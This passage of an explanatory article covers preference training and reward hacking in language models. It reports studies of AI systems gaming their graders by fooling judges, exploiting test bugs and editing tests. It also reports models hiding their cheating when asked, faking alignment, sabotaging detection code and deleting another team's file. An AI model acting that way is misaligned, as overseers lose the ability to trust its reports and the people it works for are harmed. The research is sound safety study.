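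Falling probabilities aren't always a bad sign, however. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers also fall on test data. In the 2024 scaling study, summaries at first improved as the preferred ones became less likely, and got worse only later. Preferred answers become less likely partly because the reference model has usually been trained on them already, so almost any movement away from it lowers their probability. The drop is harmful only if the answers that replace them are worse.

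### Offline and online training

The tests in the original DPO paper favoured it over reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's Reddit summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, and people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The models tested had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO is sensitive to its settings. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, studied what makes PPO work well and then reported that PPO beat DPO and the other methods in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming.

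Such comparisons change both the algorithm and the source of the answers. *Offline* training uses answers collected beforehand, while *online* training uses new answers from the current policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by running DPO both offline and online. It also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. All the policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reward model scored the chat answers, and an automatic check marked the maths. The table gives accuracy on a maths test and results on two chat tests judged by GPT-4o.

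| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, answers from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on answers newly generated by the model mattered far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. DPO with periodic updates came close to online DPO on two of the three tests, so the answers didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. The experiments used only one starting model.

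Online DPO on chat needs a separate reward model again, to label each new pair, and this brings back the reward model's weaknesses. Answers grew longer during chat training as the policies exploited the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher. The researchers used a length-adjusted score to choose which version to keep. Online DPO on chat alone also cut accuracy on the maths test from 47.4% to 35.0%.

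Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that online methods do better partly because they use a separate reward model. They compared two versions of DPO that started with the same comparisons, labelled by a gold model. The offline version used only those comparisons, while the other added three rounds of new answers, labelled using a reward model fitted to the initial comparisons. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% after 0.92 hours of training, and the version with new answers reached 72.7% after 2.67 hours.

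The reward model learned from the comparisons more reliably than the DPO policy did, although it can't have contained information that the comparisons lacked. It predicted the gold model's preferences better than the policy's implicit reward did, even though both started from the same network. When the researchers randomly flipped labels, the policy could memorise them all, while the reward model stayed at chance. A reward model has only one number to adjust per answer, whereas the implicit reward adds up a probability ratio for every token.

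Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy offline on a mixture of the original choices and the reward model's predicted probabilities. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 70% probability of winning and the two sources had equal weight, the policy's target would be 85%. Training on the mixture raised the win rate to 68.0% in 1.55 hours, closing about half the gap to the version with new answers. The new answers may account for the rest.

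Offline training is still attractive when each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) makes that case for research agents, which carry out long investigations. Its training data came from one round of attempts scored by a language model. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst gave about 21,000 comparisons for DPO, with no further attempts during training.

Offline DPO can also be safer when labels are poor. When Zhang and colleagues reversed each label with a probability of 45%, which left the labels barely better than random, offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6%. The version that trained on new answers labelled by a reward model fell to 11.3% and got worse in each round. The reward model had learned little from the noisy comparisons, and the policy trained on its mistakes. With 30% of labels reversed, the version with new answers still had a higher win rate than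 offline DPO, 54.4% against 49.1%.

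## Rewards from AI judges, rubrics and automatic tests

DPO removes the separate reward model but still needs someone to choose between answers. Human raters are slow and expensive, so since 2022 developers have automated a growing share of the judging. A language model can compare two answers or score one against a written list of criteria, called a *rubric*. In maths and programming, a simple program can often check the result, which gives a *verifiable reward*.

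| Signal | What replaces the rater's choice | What a policy can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| AI preferences | A language model's choice between two answers, guided by written principles | The judge's biases, and the errors of any reward model trained on its choices |
| Rubric | A grader's marks for each criterion | Wording that earns a mark without serving its purpose, and anything the list leaves out |
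| Verifiable reward | An answer key, a set of tests or a format check | Cases the check doesn't cover, and files or programs that affect the result |

People still write the principles, criteria and tests, but mostly in advance, whereas a human rater judges what the policy does.

### Preferences from a language model

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's, but kept human judgements of helpfulness. A model first answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written principle and rewrote them. It was then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, the trained model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model picked the better one in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A reward model trained on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness then provided the reward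 for reinforcement learning, as before.

The judge's probability for each option served as the label, so labels could reflect the judge's uncertainty. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 99% requires a gap of 4.6 points between two scores, while a target of 60% requires only 0.41. The limit therefore kept a single overconfident judgement from distorting the reward model.

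Crowd workers found the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human comparisons, at a similar level of helpfulness. With too much training, some still over-optimised and became harsh, or added the same comforting phrases to most replies to harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues argue that AI feedback only moves the problem, because the policy now trains on one model's approximation of human values and misses whatever that model misses. Unlike a large group of raters, a single judge can make the same mistake on every pair, and the reward model can then learn that mistake.

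### Marking against a rubric

A rubric splits a judgement into parts. In a common form, the grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion $j$, and the reward is the share of the available points:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the number of points the criterion is worth. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right cause, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for advising the user to see a doctor. An answer that confidently names the wrong cause but meets the other two criteria scores 0.5. An answer that admits ignorance and recommends a doctor scores only 0.2, so training favours the wrong answer. If the grader knows the right cause, the rubric's author could prevent this by giving no points to an answer that names a wrong one, much as Meta let its safety score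 override helpfulness.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, distinguishes automatic graders from graders that apply a rubric. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's interpretation of his position, a policy can hack an automatic grader but can only flatter or sway one that applies a rubric.

A language model can misjudge answers even when it has a reference solution to compare them with. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues used such a judge to provide rewards. During one training run, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that normally introduce a solution, which the judge accepted as correct. Several other judges, including commercial models, also accepted such phrases. The researchers then trained a judge with 20,000 extra examples of these empty answers, all marked wrong, and it rejected nearly all such answers.

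Any person would have rejected those answers, so this failure is much like the modelling gap in a learned reward model. It could be fixed because the exploit was obvious. A judge that prefers a well-presented wrong answer is harder to correct, because somebody first has to notice that the answer is wrong.

### Why DeepSeek avoided neural reward models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model it had trained using automatic checks. DeepSeek started from a base model, without first giving it example answers to imitate. The checks rewarded correct final answers, programs that passed their tests, and reasoning set out in the required format. The model's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

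DeepSeek explained that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the process. In the earlier Atari experiments, too, new policies exploited frozen reward models, and retraining them required a steady supply of labels.

DeepSeek used some neural judges to train R1, its model for general use. When DeepSeek selected example solutions for R1 to imitate, a language model compared some of them with the reference answers. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, automatic checks still marked maths, code and logic, but learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests, which have no answer key. According to the *Nature* version of the paper, DeepSeek used rewards from these models only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that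 longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

A correct final answer also gives little evidence of how the policy reached it. Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the outcome can encourage a policy to guess or to make up the reasoning it presents.

### How a broken task teaches cheating

R1-Zero trained with GRPO. If attempt $i$ in a group of attempts at the same task earns reward $r_i$, GRPO strengthens or weakens it according to

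$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a programming task, and passing the tests earns 1 point.

| What happens | Weight on the exploit | Weight on each honest success | Weight on each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest solutions and one exploit pass | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| Only the exploit passes | 2.65 | – | −0.38 |
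| Nothing passes | – | – | 0 |

The exploit gets the same credit as an honest solution when the task is solvable. If a mistake in the tests makes the task impossible, the exploit is the only attempt that training strengthens, and the weight on it is more than three times as large. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

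The last row also matters, because training can't strengthen an exploit that the policy never tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to use reinforcement learning to teach open models to exploit flawed programming tests. The models learned slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for exploits. The Llama models were also much worse at finding exploits when asked. A model that doesn't cheat on a flawed test may therefore be too weak to find the flaw.

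### Reward that rises faster than accuracy

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) measured how the choice of automatic reward affects cheating in models that answer questions about images. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on several rewards. In one task, the model answered questions about charts but earned reward only for the format of its answer. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. For each unit of added reward, accuracy improved by 0.172, compared with at least 0.724 when correct answers also earned reward.

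In another task, the policy had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored the structure of the reply and strongly favoured refusal. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a check for keywords about details of the image. A much larger model then judged the replies, and the table shows the share of the smallest policy's replies that it classed as reward hacking.

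| Reward | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and refusal | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Plus keywords from the reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Plus keywords about the image | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Checking the answer helped, but the extra check on the image made things worse. A policy can mention plausible objects without looking for them, so the additional keywords gave it more to exploit. Larger models cheated less: with the simplest reward, the cheating rate on clear cases fell from 42.6% to 18.3% at 32 billion parameters. However, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest policy's replies as worse than those of the model it started from.

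Yao and colleagues also report that using a language model to check the visual evidence reduced hacking, whereas a keyword check had increased it. They tested the keyword check on the safety task and the language model on charts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checker from that of the task. The same language model also judged the safety replies. If one model helps both to set the reward and to measure the result, a policy that exploits the model's mistakes will look better than it is.

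Their advice to use GRPO when a reward is unreliable needs similar caution. It rests on an extreme test in which one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other reply lost 1. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53%, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO. But on the smallest model, GRPO also raised the reward most slowly, so some of its apparent resistance to hacking may be slow learning that longer training would overcome.

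### A flawed test and a flawed reward model

A flawed test and a flawed reward model can both lead to reward hacking, and better optimisation can make either failure worse.

Reward models and automatic tests make errors for different reasons. A reward model's mistakes depend partly on chance, so averaging several models helps. A test doesn't learn from data, so if its author forgot a case, neither running more copies nor collecting more human comparisons will add it. But an engineer who finds the mistake can often fix it by correcting a few lines of code and know exactly what has changed, which is harder to do with a mistaken preference in a neural network.

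A pass-or-fail reward also has a maximum, since a program that passes every test can't score higher. The damage from reward hacking can come all at once, when the policy finds an exploit, so there may be no peak in actual quality at which to stop training.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model does little to prevent such exploits. If the reference model uses an exploit once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Anthropic used for its 2022 assistants, the penalty is 0.007 points, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. Code that uses the exploit may also look ordinary.

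Agents also make reward tampering a practical danger. An agent that works on a computer may be able to change the tests, the records of its work or the program that computes its score, and stricter tests won't prevent that.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, then compared three ways to detect it after the fact: extra hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. A failed hidden test could result from cheating or an honest bug, and a judge that reads the code can often tell which.

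### Two Anthropic studies of how cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might also start to misbehave on other tasks. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Anthropic researchers then looked for the same effect in models that had learned to cheat on automatic tests.

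In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, and its average score on six measures of misalignment began to rise once it was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

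The researchers also trained a model on the same tasks with a penalty for cheating, and its misalignment scores did not rise. The invented documents also did not raise the scores before reinforcement learning began. These controls are good evidence that learning to cheat caused the wider misalignment. But the study doesn't show how often a model would discover the exploits on its own, because this model had received hints.

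The effects of reward hacking depended heavily on what the training instructions said about it. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training removed the wider misalignment, even though the model still learned to hack. The Decoder reported in a headline that strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. One reading is that a model learns to break rules in general when it hacks against instructions, but learns only a way to finish the task when hacking is allowed.

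Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more limited result in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on many graded tasks. It did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

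A news report by Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, summarises Anthropic's August research more pessimistically, saying that models' habit of cheating developed into more serious misalignment. The two accounts are compatible if the serious misbehaviour happened in situations where the model expected to be graded.

Several differences between the studies could explain their findings. The 2025 model began as a pretrained network, whereas Hacker Opus was a version of Claude, whose other training may have given it firmer habits in ordinary conversation. The 2025 study offers some support for this, because after standard safety training with chat-style prompts, its model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. The cheating may also have had a different meaning in each study. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker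 Opus could treat hacking a grader as part of passing its training and so had no reason to behave like a villain elsewhere. Neither explanation is established, because the studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

The August result fits what OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it infers its grader rewards. Such a model would behave differently once it detected a grader, whatever the subject of the task.

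It is only partly reassuring when reward hacking is confined to graded tasks. An agent's everyday work often includes tests to pass and targets to meet, so a model could easily mistake a real task for a graded one. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* also found that training GPT-4.1 to imitate reward hacking on tasks where it did little harm raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious consequences from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the hacking to carry over.

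### Cheating by current models

Models also cheat on tests outside their training. In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the AI evaluation group METR, described models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they weren't simply misunderstanding what users wanted. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

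Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Agents also copied cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected, with 34% still cheating in that case. Some agents may have read the instructions as permission to cheat, but that can't explain why agents who had seen a cheat were more likely to cheat than those who hadn't.

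The most recent comparison across companies is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
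|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The tracker's page gives the rates for GPT-6.2 and the two Gemini 4 models, and Faisal reports the others. In its press release, Gray Swan (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a partly different group of OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the exact figures depend on which versions it tested.

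Small differences in the table mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among the low scorers is uncertain. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance. Very different patterns of cheating can also produce the same average. A model scores 4% if it always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheats in one of every 25 runs of each scenario.

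The Gray Swan benchmark counts an agent as reward hacking if it tricks a scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent failed to respect the purpose of the request, which may or may not be a result of flawed rewards in training. The benchmark tests finished models, so it can't show which part of their training caused their behavior.

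The ranking also shows that more capable models don't always cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes from recent evidence that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. But Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's newest models cheated least of all. Developers may have repaired their training tasks or penalised cheating directly. The low rates could also mean that the newest models are better at recognising a test.

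Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and has published a policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private testing to AI companies. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, so the models at the top and bottom of the ranking both come from paying customers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the scenarios.
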